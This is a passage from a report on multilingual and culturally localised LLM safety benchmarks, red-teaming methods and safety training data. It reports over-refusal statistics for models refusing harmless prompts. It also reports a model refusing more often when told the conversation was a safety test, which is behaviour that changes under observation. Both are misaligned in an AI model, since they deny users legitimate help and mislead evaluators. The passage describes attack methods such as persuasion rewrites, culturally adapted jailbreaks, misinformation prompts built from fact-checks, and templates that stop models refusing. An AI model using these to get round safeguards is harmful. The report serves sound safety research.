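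The Korean setting was less effective than the American one at getting past safety training, although the researchers had expected it to evade training designed around Western examples. Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the average score by about 10 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. In English, all 14 models scored lower with the Korean setting.

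One reason may be that the attacks had become weaker. Red-teamers had refined them against mainly American models, and a new language or new names can stop a carefully worded trick from working. To check this, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak tactics, leaving short, direct requests. The average difference between languages shrank to about one percentage point. Closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but open models from companies outside Korea complied more often, by 6 points. Much of those open models' apparent safety in Korean was therefore probably due to weakened attacks.

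The models had also become more cautious in general. They refused harmless Korean prompts more often than harmless English ones, in some cases about twice as often. But refusals don't explain the whole difference, because even when they engaged with the attack, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean.

Lee and colleagues discuss two other Korean tests that had opposite results. In CAGE, prompts adapted to Korean culture succeeded more often than direct translations. In KSAFE-MM, attack success was higher for culturally grounded prompts, some of which included images. They think the results differ partly because KSAFE-MM includes new questions about sensitive Korean history and social issues, whereas ROK-FORTRESS keeps the original threat and changes the names. Changing the names doesn't test how a model handles a harm that has no American counterpart.

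### New prompts for Nigeria

The African study includes prompts about harms specific to Nigeria. The researchers adapted 172 of its 400 prompts from existing English test sets by adding Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and locally available materials. They wrote the other 228 to cover problems those sets did not, such as political rumours on Nigerian social media. They then translated all 400 into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with local languages. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 2,160 answers from six models.

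The Pidgin results are more informative than the Yoruba ones, because poor comprehension lowered several of the Yoruba attack success rates (ASRs). Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts and gave harmful answers to 28%, compared with 13% in English. The larger Llama model's ASR rose from 16% in English to 31% in Pidgin, although it understood the two languages about equally well.

Attacks in Pidgin succeeded most often when they asked for stereotypes about Nigerian groups, at 44% of the time. Requests for dangerous instructions succeeded 27% of the time, and the models refused more than half of them. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise openly dangerous requests better than socially harmful ones. Their definitions may explain some of the difference, since they also counted overly positive generalisations about a group as harmful.

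The study doesn't report results for the new prompts separately from the adapted ones, so it can't show whether Nigerian harms are harder for models to handle than general ones. Its comprehension scores also probably measure something besides understanding, since GPT-4o Mini scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba.

### Resisting attacks and noticing local problems

Choi and colleagues tested two abilities in ten countries, using one language per country (Hindi for India). The first test contains 450 jailbreaks per country. Half of the harm categories, such as voice phishing and election disinformation, are the same for every country, and the other half are specific to each country. A language model with web search proposed the country-specific categories, another model checked them, and two native speakers picked the best.

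The researchers then ran an ordinary automated search and kept attacks that had worked on each of three target models. This shows that a program can find attacks for local risks once someone has listed those risks. But the native speakers chose from the model's suggestions, so the list could still be missing risks the model never suggested.

The second test contains 100 everyday requests per country, each with a cultural or legal problem hidden in a minor detail. In a Turkish example, the user's plans include throwing away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The model passes if it mentions the problem while helping with the rest, so it doesn't have to refuse.

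The table shows results for five of the ten leading models tested, all of which now have successors.

| Model | ASR, ten countries | ASR, India | Hidden problems noticed, ten countries | Hidden problems noticed, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 68.2% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 35.8% | 25.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 36.7% | 76.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 48.7% | 64.4% | 63.0% |
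| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 93.1% | 11.5% | 4.0% |

Gemini detected the most cultural problems, far more than Grok, but attacks succeeded more often on Gemini than on Grok. Across all ten models, those with a lower attack success rate (ASR) tended to detect more problems (a correlation of −0.74), but the three open models account for most of that correlation. Among the seven closed models, it was only −0.27 and could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore can't use a low ASR as evidence that a model can identify problems involving local customs and laws.

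On average, the ten models detected 37.7% of the Indian problems, the lowest share for any country, compared with 69.5% of the American ones. Language may explain part of this gap. When prompted in English, the models detected more of the problems in countries with non-European languages, so some information was harder for them to use in Hindi than in English.

Models also failed to apply knowledge they had. The ten models recognised 83.2% of the problems when a short question raised the sensitive act directly, but 49.9% when the same problems were details in a larger task. The gap matters for safety too, because a user who doesn't know about a law has no reason to ask about it.

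### Outside tests of Sarvam AI's models

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, including Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. Some of these models seemed safe because they hadn't understood the attack. Of the seven with an attack success rate below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals. The Sarvam models didn't have this problem. Only 2.7% of the 30B's 450 answers and 1.6% of the 105B's 450 were irrelevant or incoherent.

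Those figures don't show how the remaining answers divide between refusals and harmful replies. But they mean that any test of these two models on Hindi attacks measures their safety training more than their command of Hindi. The study also predates the weights Sarvam AI released in November 2026.

Other tests of Sarvam-M, the company's earlier 24-billion-parameter model, seem to contradict one another. Inspect India Evals reports that Sarvam-M refused 100% of harmful requests in its multilingual safety test. It also reports a score of 100% on a test about India's digital public services, in which a model must refuse to help with identity or payment fraud but still explain how to enrol in Aadhaar.

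Each of those scores comes from five prompts. A model that refused 75% of harmful requests would have about a 24% chance of refusing all five (0.75⁵). The ministry's team describes the run as a pilot and recommends at least 50 prompts per task. Its tests of Aadhaar and payment fraud are a good match for the risks Sarvam AI says it covered, so a full run on the newer models would be valuable.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested Sarvam-M on 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. The model refused between 77% and 82% of them in each language, and between 88% and 94% when a note said that the conversation was a safety test. With the note, it also refused more harmless Bengali prompts (15.0%, up from 8.5%). A model may therefore look safer, and more cautious, in a test it can recognise than it is for ordinary users.

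In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) found much weaker protection when they disguised the requests. They rewrote 300 harmful questions using six persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority, and used Google Translate to translate them into four Indian languages. Sarvam-M's attack success rate ranged from 57% to 79% depending on the technique, averaging about 70%. Llama 3.1 8B was about as vulnerable.

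| Test | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inspect India Evals* | Sarvam-M | 5 direct harmful requests | Refused all 5 |
| *Inspect India Evals* | Sarvam-M | 5 jailbreaks over several turns | Resisted 4 |
| Garg and colleagues | Sarvam-M | 199 harmful requests in each of 6 languages | Refused 77–82% |
| Mondal and colleagues | Sarvam-M | 1,800 persuasive prompts in each of 4 languages | Harmful answers to about 70% |
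| Choi and colleagues | Sarvam 30B and 105B | 450 jailbreaks for India | Irrelevant or incoherent answers to 2.7% and 1.6% |

Most of the disagreement about Sarvam-M probably comes from the difference between direct and disguised requests. Results for many other models also differ between the two. The studies also define harm differently. Mondal and colleagues include financial advice and political lobbying, where some developers would allow a full answer. Mondal and colleagues and Garg and colleagues both translated general harmful prompts from English, so neither study tests risks specific to India well.

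Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's other test, *IndicJR* (2026), gave about 45,000 prompts in South Asian languages to 12 models, including Sarvam 1 Base. A base model has usually had no safety fine-tuning, so its results would reveal little about the training Sarvam AI later gave the 30B and 105B.

### When the answer depends on where the user is

Pluralis more directly tests risks that depend on location. Local experts in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan created the prompts, which now number 6,448 in eight languages. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, and neither is a problem alone. For example, a user asks "Should I gift this?" and attaches a photo of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral, so the gift can cause serious offence.

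Local raters score each answer separately for safety and for cultural appropriateness. Encouraging a user to give a clock as a gift where this is a social blunder is safe but inappropriate. Encouraging a user to take an e-cigarette to Singapore is unsafe because the user could face a criminal charge. A single harm label would not distinguish between these two cases.

Early results suggest that a prompt's language affects how safely a model responds, even when the country stays the same. On a scale where 0 is safest, the smallest of three models tested scored 0.17 on Indian prompts in English and 0.46 on the same prompts in Hindi. This is only a rough indication, because the comparison used about 30 prompts per language and relied on the judges that missed so many violations.

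A user's language also doesn't reliably show where they are. Pluralis has Tamil prompts for both India and Singapore, which have different laws. Someone who asks in Hindi about the sex of a fetus may live in a country where clinics routinely disclose it. A model that assumes every Hindi speaker is in India will wrongly withhold ordinary medical information from some of them, but one that ignores the chance that they are in India may help others break Indian law. Parrish and colleagues found that giving models the location changed their answers, but they leave open how much a model should adapt to the user.

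### Whose rules define harm

A developer that knows a country's rules still has to decide which ones the model should enforce. People who live there have the strongest claim to set the categories, because they suffer the harm and can recognise it. A team in California would be unlikely to think of *jeonse* fraud, and might mistake the kidnapping rumour for a neighbourhood notice.

But local rules also include laws that protect the powerful. Choi and colleagues' cultural test has a category called "Legal Landmines", which covers blasphemy, insults to monarchs and limits on online speech. Users benefit from knowing about such laws, but that doesn't mean a model should refuse to criticise a king or a religion wherever doing so is a crime.

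A common minimum standard based on human rights would limit how far a model defers to local rules. It could require every version of a model to refuse help with ethnic violence, even where local opinion tolerates it. It could also protect peaceful criticism of a government in countries where the law forbids it. International human rights law allows some limits on speech, such as those necessary to protect other people's rights, so courts and countries disagree about where the limits lie. This minimum would settle the extreme cases and leave many of the ordinary ones to local judgment.

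Adapting a model to local sensitivities can lead to censorship even without a bad law. In IndicSafe, more than 60% of answers to political and religious prompts were either unsafe or refusals. A developer could lower the unsafe share by having the model refuse anything that mentions caste or religion. This would improve the model's ASR, but people who want to understand or report discrimination would lose a source of help.

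Telling users about a rule is often better than enforcing it. A model can explain that mocking the monarch is a crime in the country they plan to visit and still discuss the monarchy. This doesn't work for the kidnapping rumour, because warning the user wouldn't protect the people a mob might attack. The case for refusal is therefore stronger when an answer would endanger others than when the main risk is that the user breaks a speech law. Pluralis doesn't make this distinction, because its safety rating counts help with any locally illegal act as unsafe, and such acts could include forbidden speech.

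People within a country also disagree about what is harmful. Agreement between Pluralis raters was only moderate in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. India's Hindi and Tamil groups had four raters each, all Hindu, although the prompts often concern relations between religions. The benchmark combines three ratings by majority vote, which can hide a minority's view even when the raters are a fair sample. If 20% of people consider a statement harmful, a random panel of three will label it harmful only about 10% of the time.

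## Making training data for local risks

Attack programs seldom find local risks on their own, so a developer has to supply the local knowledge. Local people can write the prompts, or a program can draw on published local sources or the information a language model already contains about a country.

### Prompts written by local people

The Aya red-teaming data is an early collection written by people. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and label each harm as global or local. People recognise global harms almost everywhere, while recognising local ones takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt assumes that the Badjao, an indigenous group long left out of the education system, should not go to school.

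The writers labelled 2,529 of the 7,419 prompts (34%) as local. The share was 34% in Hindi and ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These differences may reflect the writers as much as the places. The Hindi writers typed in Roman letters, as many people do, but the researchers converted their prompts to Hindi script before using them, so the experiments don't show how a model handles Hindi in Roman letters.

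The collection was too small to train on directly, so the researchers took 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, and had a language model write variations. Two models answered each variation, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. They then trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model, in six of the languages, with safety examples making up about 15% of the data. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to about 26% of the local prompts and 36% of the global ones. The table shows the rates afterwards.

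| Safety data | SFT, local harms | SFT, global harms | SFT and DPO, local harms | SFT and DPO, global harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 12.7% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts. After preference optimisation (DPO), training on local data alone worked best for both local and global harms. Adding global examples unexpectedly made the result worse, but the experiment would need repeating before a developer dropped global data because of it. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, the method Sarvam AI describes, the choice of data changed the results by less than two percentage points.

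So much may have carried over because many local prompts, like the one about the Badjao, involve local forms of a common harm. These results provide little evidence about the question of which Indian clinic will reveal the sex of a fetus, which doesn't involve such a harm.

GPT-4 also scored the answers, but more leniently than native speakers did. Native speakers who rated a sample found harm in 56.7% of the original model's answers, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4. After SFT and DPO, the figures fell to 30.5% and 14.4%. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be poorly calibrated on local examples. They also found that harmful answers to local prompts in French became more common after training, even though the overall French rate fell.

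### Attacks built from fact-checks

Fact-checkers already record which false stories spread in a country, whom they target and why they are false. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) turned this material into attack prompts. They collected 9,815 fact-checks from 2022 to 2024, in English and Hindi for India and in English and Spanish for the United States.

A program grouped similar claims into 501 clusters, each representing a wider story. GPT-4o then turned each cluster into a knowledge graph, a list of the people, groups and places in the story and the connections between them. An attacker model used the graph to write a request for a social media post that would spread the story. A judge model checked that each request was harmful, and a researcher who knew the place removed any that were incoherent or contained no misinformation.

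When the researchers grouped all the claims into clusters, 95% of the clusters drew most of their claims from a single combination of language and country, which supports using local sources. English-language misinformation in India therefore differed from that in the United States, so a developer can't cover India just by including Indian languages.

Attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in every language and country for several of the four models tested. Grouping the claims raised the success rate by 14% on average over single claims, and adding the graphs raised it another 9%. All four models, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, are now old. Cuevas and colleagues consider the graphs most useful for showing human red-teamers which people and events a story involves.

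They didn't train a model on the prompts, but a developer could. The original fact-check would also help the developer write the target answer, because it explains what is wrong with the story. A model could then correct the claim as well as refuse to write the post.

The method can keep up with new rumours as long as fact-checkers do. It is designed to find stories like the child-kidnapping rumours of 2018. It won't produce the clinic question, because that question contains no false claim, and it is of little use in languages without active fact-checkers. Even in the United States, it had only 646 fact-checks in Spanish.

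### Adapting proven attacks to another culture

A developer that already has effective English attacks can try to adapt them for another country. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) separates an attack's goal and structure from its cultural details. A program then fills the reusable structure, called a "semantic mold", with content from the new culture and its laws, so the resulting attack can describe a threat that makes sense there. The researchers used this method to build KoRSET, a Korean test set that exposed more weaknesses than direct translations did.

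*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* reported a similar result in Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer. It compared each culturally adapted prompt with a direct translation of the same original. The adapted prompts had a higher ASR in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. All the models were small and open.

These prompts still need answers. *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment* builds training data from CAGE's list of Korean harms, with written guidelines for each category based on Korean law and social norms. Three leading models each answer the prompts under these guidelines, and the researchers use the answers for DPO. With guidelines like these, researchers could specify how to handle a question whose harm depends on local law, which they can't do with a better attack prompt alone.

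### Removing the harmful terms

MSafeTemp, released in October 2026 by three researchers at ETH Zurich, is the largest of these efforts. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes how they expanded 2,500 harmful English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They reserved 500 of the original prompts, and all the prompts made from them, for testing. They also expanded 200 HarmBench requests into a separate test in 60 languages.

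The process has six main steps:

1. Google's Gemma 4 31B finds the few words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces each with a labelled slot. The result is a template.
2. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template makes sense and otherwise matches the original.
3. Gemma translates the text around the slots. The judge checks the translation, and Gemma corrects any passages it marks.
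4. Gemma writes two paraphrases of the template.
5. Gemma fills the slots with generic harmful terms, harmless terms or, where they fit, local harmful terms.
6. The judge checks the finished prompts for fluency, coherence and faithfulness to the original, and confirms that each is harmful or harmless as intended.

For example, suppose the original prompt asks for an advertisement for counterfeit medicine. With the product removed, three made-up versions for India could look like this:

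| Version | Term in the slot | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Counterfeit medicine | Refuse |
| Local | Forged Aadhaar cards | Refuse |
| Harmless | Handmade soap | Write the advertisement |

A model with good safety training often refuses to translate or adapt a harmful prompt. It is less likely to refuse to translate or paraphrase a template, because the harmful terms have been removed. The developer can therefore use a capable, safety-trained model for most of the work. The model may still refuse when it fills the slots, since it then has to write out the finished prompts.

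The local terms come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, organisations, events, public figures and sensitive ideas. Gemma wrote the cards, and Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 checked them. Before a term is used, a judge checks that it fits the slot and the sentence and would not turn a victim into a perpetrator. Only 28% of the templates in the larger set passed this check, so localised prompts make up about 5% of the dataset.

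The harmless versions serve as look-alikes for the harmful ones. The researchers divide them into prompts that a model can answer in full and prompts that need a partial answer, similar to OpenAI's safe completions. They measure over-refusal only on the first group, where a refusal is clearly a mistake.

### What the localised prompts found

The table shows results for five open models on the HarmBench prompts. The over-refusal column covers the matching harmless prompts.

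| Model | ASR, English originals | ASR, translated | ASR, localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |

An English test would have ranked Olmo joint first and Llama last, but after translation Olmo had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the five models. GPT-OSS stayed safe in every language but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Qwen did well on both measures here, though it refused 17.0% of the harmless prompts in the other test set.

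Localised prompts usually had a lower ASR than translated ones. In the main comparison, this was true for five of the seven models on HarmBench and six of the seven on the other set. Apertus-8B was an exception on HarmBench. Local terms may lower ASR by making a harm more obvious. For example, a request that names a real extremist group may be easier to recognise as harmful than one about an unnamed group. The researchers also note that a local term can make a prompt more severe than the original.

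This seems to conflict with the Korean and Southeast Asian results, but the methods change different things. MSafeTemp mostly keeps the English scenario and replaces its terms, whereas CAGE adapts the threat itself to local culture and law. Attacks also became weaker in Lee and colleagues' ROK-FORTRESS, which, like MSafeTemp, kept the original threat and changed the names.

The localised prompts may still be useful if they expose different failures. To test this, the researchers compared generic and local terms in otherwise identical requests, using Apertus-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B in 12 languages. The two versions had similar success rates, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. Of those that succeeded in only one, about 45% succeeded only with local terms.

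If 100 requests succeeded in at least one version, about 42 would succeed in both, 32 only with generic terms and 26 only with local ones. A developer who tested only the generic terms would miss about a quarter of the failures.

That doesn't prove the terms have to be local. Elsewhere in the study, testing one set of generic terms per template missed roughly half of the templates that would have failed with some other set. A second set of generic terms might therefore have exposed many new failures too. Comparing two generic sets would show how much overlap to expect by chance, but the researchers don't report this comparison. Their evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that translation alone can't expose these failures.

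### Training on the templates

The researchers fine-tuned several models on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instructions, then applied DPO using answers sampled from the fine-tuned models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and OR-Bench is the over-refusal test by Cui and colleagues.

| Model and stage | ASR, HarmBench prompts | Over-refusal, matching harmless prompts | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | GSM8K score |
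|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 84.0 |
| Llama, SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 35.7% | 67.9 |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 24.8% | 68.5 |
| Olmo, original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 52.5% | 83.0 |
| Olmo, SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 75.6 |
| Olmo, SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 49.8% | 76.2 |

SFT removed about nine tenths of Llama's harmful answers and four fifths of Olmo's. It also increased refusals of the matching harmless prompts, even though the training data included many such prompts.

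DPO then undid most of this increase for Llama, partly because of how the researchers sampled the training pairs. For a harmful prompt, they needed both a refusal and an unsafe answer from the model, but it seldom gave unsafe answers after SFT. For a harmless prompt, they paired a helpful answer with a refusal, and could prompt the model to refuse if it didn't do so on its own. As a result, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model taught the model to answer harmless prompts.

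Llama's final over-refusal rate of 5.3% still understates how much it over-refuses, because the harmless test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. On OR-Bench, whose prompts did not come from that process, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The researchers' judge classified about 20% of OR-Bench's prompts as harmful, so a perfect model would refuse some of them, but this can't easily explain such a large rise.

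Olmo's over-refusal on the matching prompts rose only outside English. In English it was 10.3% before training and 10.1% after DPO, while in Swahili it rose from 0.3% to 45.1% and in Bengali from 0.2% to 17.3%. Llama's over-refusal also rose in the Indian languages tested, from 1.7% to 5.8% in Hindi and from 0.3% to 10.6% in Bengali.

Performance in mathematics fell sharply, but the safety data may not have caused all of the drop. General instructions made up almost three quarters of the training mixture, and the researchers suspect that the quality of these instructions and the aggressive training settings contributed. Llama had already been through Meta's own instruction training, so the new mixture may have replaced better learned behaviour with worse. Sarvam AI followed SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which might recover a loss of this kind.

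It is also unclear how much the local terms helped. After SFT and DPO, Llama's ASR on localised prompts fell from 14.0% to 0.7% in the languages it had trained on. But localised harmful prompts made up 1.8% of the training mixture, and the study reports no version trained without them, so the generic prompts may have caused most of the drop.

### Gains in languages left out of training

The HarmBench test covers 16 languages that were not in the training data. The table compares the average ASR on prompts translated into these languages with the average for the training languages other than English.

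| Model | Training languages, before | Training languages, after | Unseen languages, before | Unseen languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

In two of the unseen languages that are widely spoken in South Asia, Llama's ASR fell from 22.8% to 1.5% (Urdu) and from 30.9% to 3.5% (Nepali). This is encouraging for a developer that can't make data in every Indian language, although Urdu is close to Hindi, which was in the training set. The test had no Tamil, Telugu, Kannada or Malayalam prompts.

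Some languages also had worse results than the averages suggest. Apertus's ASR in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Olmo's ASR in Amharic, a language it had trained on, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Safety training can apparently transfer well to most new languages and still make a model less safe in one that the developer included.

The gain looks smaller on tests from outside the project. On MultiJail, Llama's average ASR outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. On the Aya red-teaming prompts, only 0.8% of its answers were harmful before the training, which left little room for improvement, and 0.5% were harmful afterwards.

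### How reliable the local knowledge is

MSafeTemp uses cultural cards instead of local writers, so anything missing from a card is also missing from the data. The researchers reviewed cards by hand only for the few languages that they knew and had used to develop the method. Gemini corrected errors in the other cards, but it may have the same gaps in local knowledge as the language model that wrote them.

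The cards are also written as if each language belonged to one culture. One Bengali card has to cover both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal, whose laws and politics differ. A developer in India would need cards for countries and communities as well as languages.

Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked some of the prompts and rated them 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. Cultural fit varied from 4.86 in Bulgarian to 3.23 in Greek, which had only one rater. But the study had only 15 submissions in 11 languages, ten of them European. None was in a language of South Asia or Africa, so the ratings give no direct evidence about the Hindi or Bengali prompts.

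The raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. Some thought that a softened or fictional version still asked for something harmful. If they were right, some of the measured over-refusals were reasonable refusals. Training on prompts wrongly labeled harmless could also teach a model to answer requests that it should refuse or answer only in part.

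The automatic judge is another source of uncertainty. When the researchers had two other models judge a sample of answers, their agreement with the main judge on harm was only moderate (kappas of 0.40 and 0.46). The main judge was stricter and counted partly compliant answers as harmful when the others did not. Llama's ASR fell sharply after the full training under all three judges, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than the exact figures.

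Better cards and judges would still leave a gap, because every MSafeTemp prompt starts as an English prompt with harmful words to remove. The process could add Indian people and places to such a prompt, but it would have no basis for selecting the clinic question, which contains no harmful words. Someone who knows the law would have to add that question to the starting set and write the answer.

### Filters trained on culturally adapted data

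Developers can also use local examples to train the separate classifiers that check prompts and answers. One such classifier is the 4-billion-parameter safety-labelling model in *IndicGuard*. It builds on CultureGuard, a 2025 dataset and classifier whose developers found that general moderation systems often overlook harms that depend on culture, regional dialects and local forms of attack.

IndicGuard takes culturally adapted Hindi examples from Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, an existing multilingual dataset, and uses Google Translate to convert them into the other Indian languages. The Tamil examples therefore contain risks chosen for a Hindi dataset, not risks that Tamil speakers identified.

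The finished filter performed worst on culturally adapted harms. Its average F1 score for answers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 on these harms, 0.87 on general harms and 0.94 on jailbreaks. In six Indian languages left out of training, its overall score for answers ranged from 0.78 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali. Its score for culturally adapted answers in Konkani was 0.70.

IndicGuard outscored CultureGuard by about 0.056 on average in the languages they share. Its test examples came from the same translated collection as its training examples, which probably helped. The developers say that each added type of training data improved the filter, but their summary table doesn't show how much the cultural data contributed, because it compares types of test prompt rather than versions of the filter trained with and without that data.

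The filter's reported over-refusal rate of 0% on XSTest is also doubtful. The published percentages match a calculation that counts one of the 450 prompts as harmless and 449 as harmful, but the standard XSTest set has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The percentages also imply that the filter flagged 263 prompts. If the developers used the standard set, at least 63 of the flagged prompts were harmless, and the true over-refusal rate was at least 25%.
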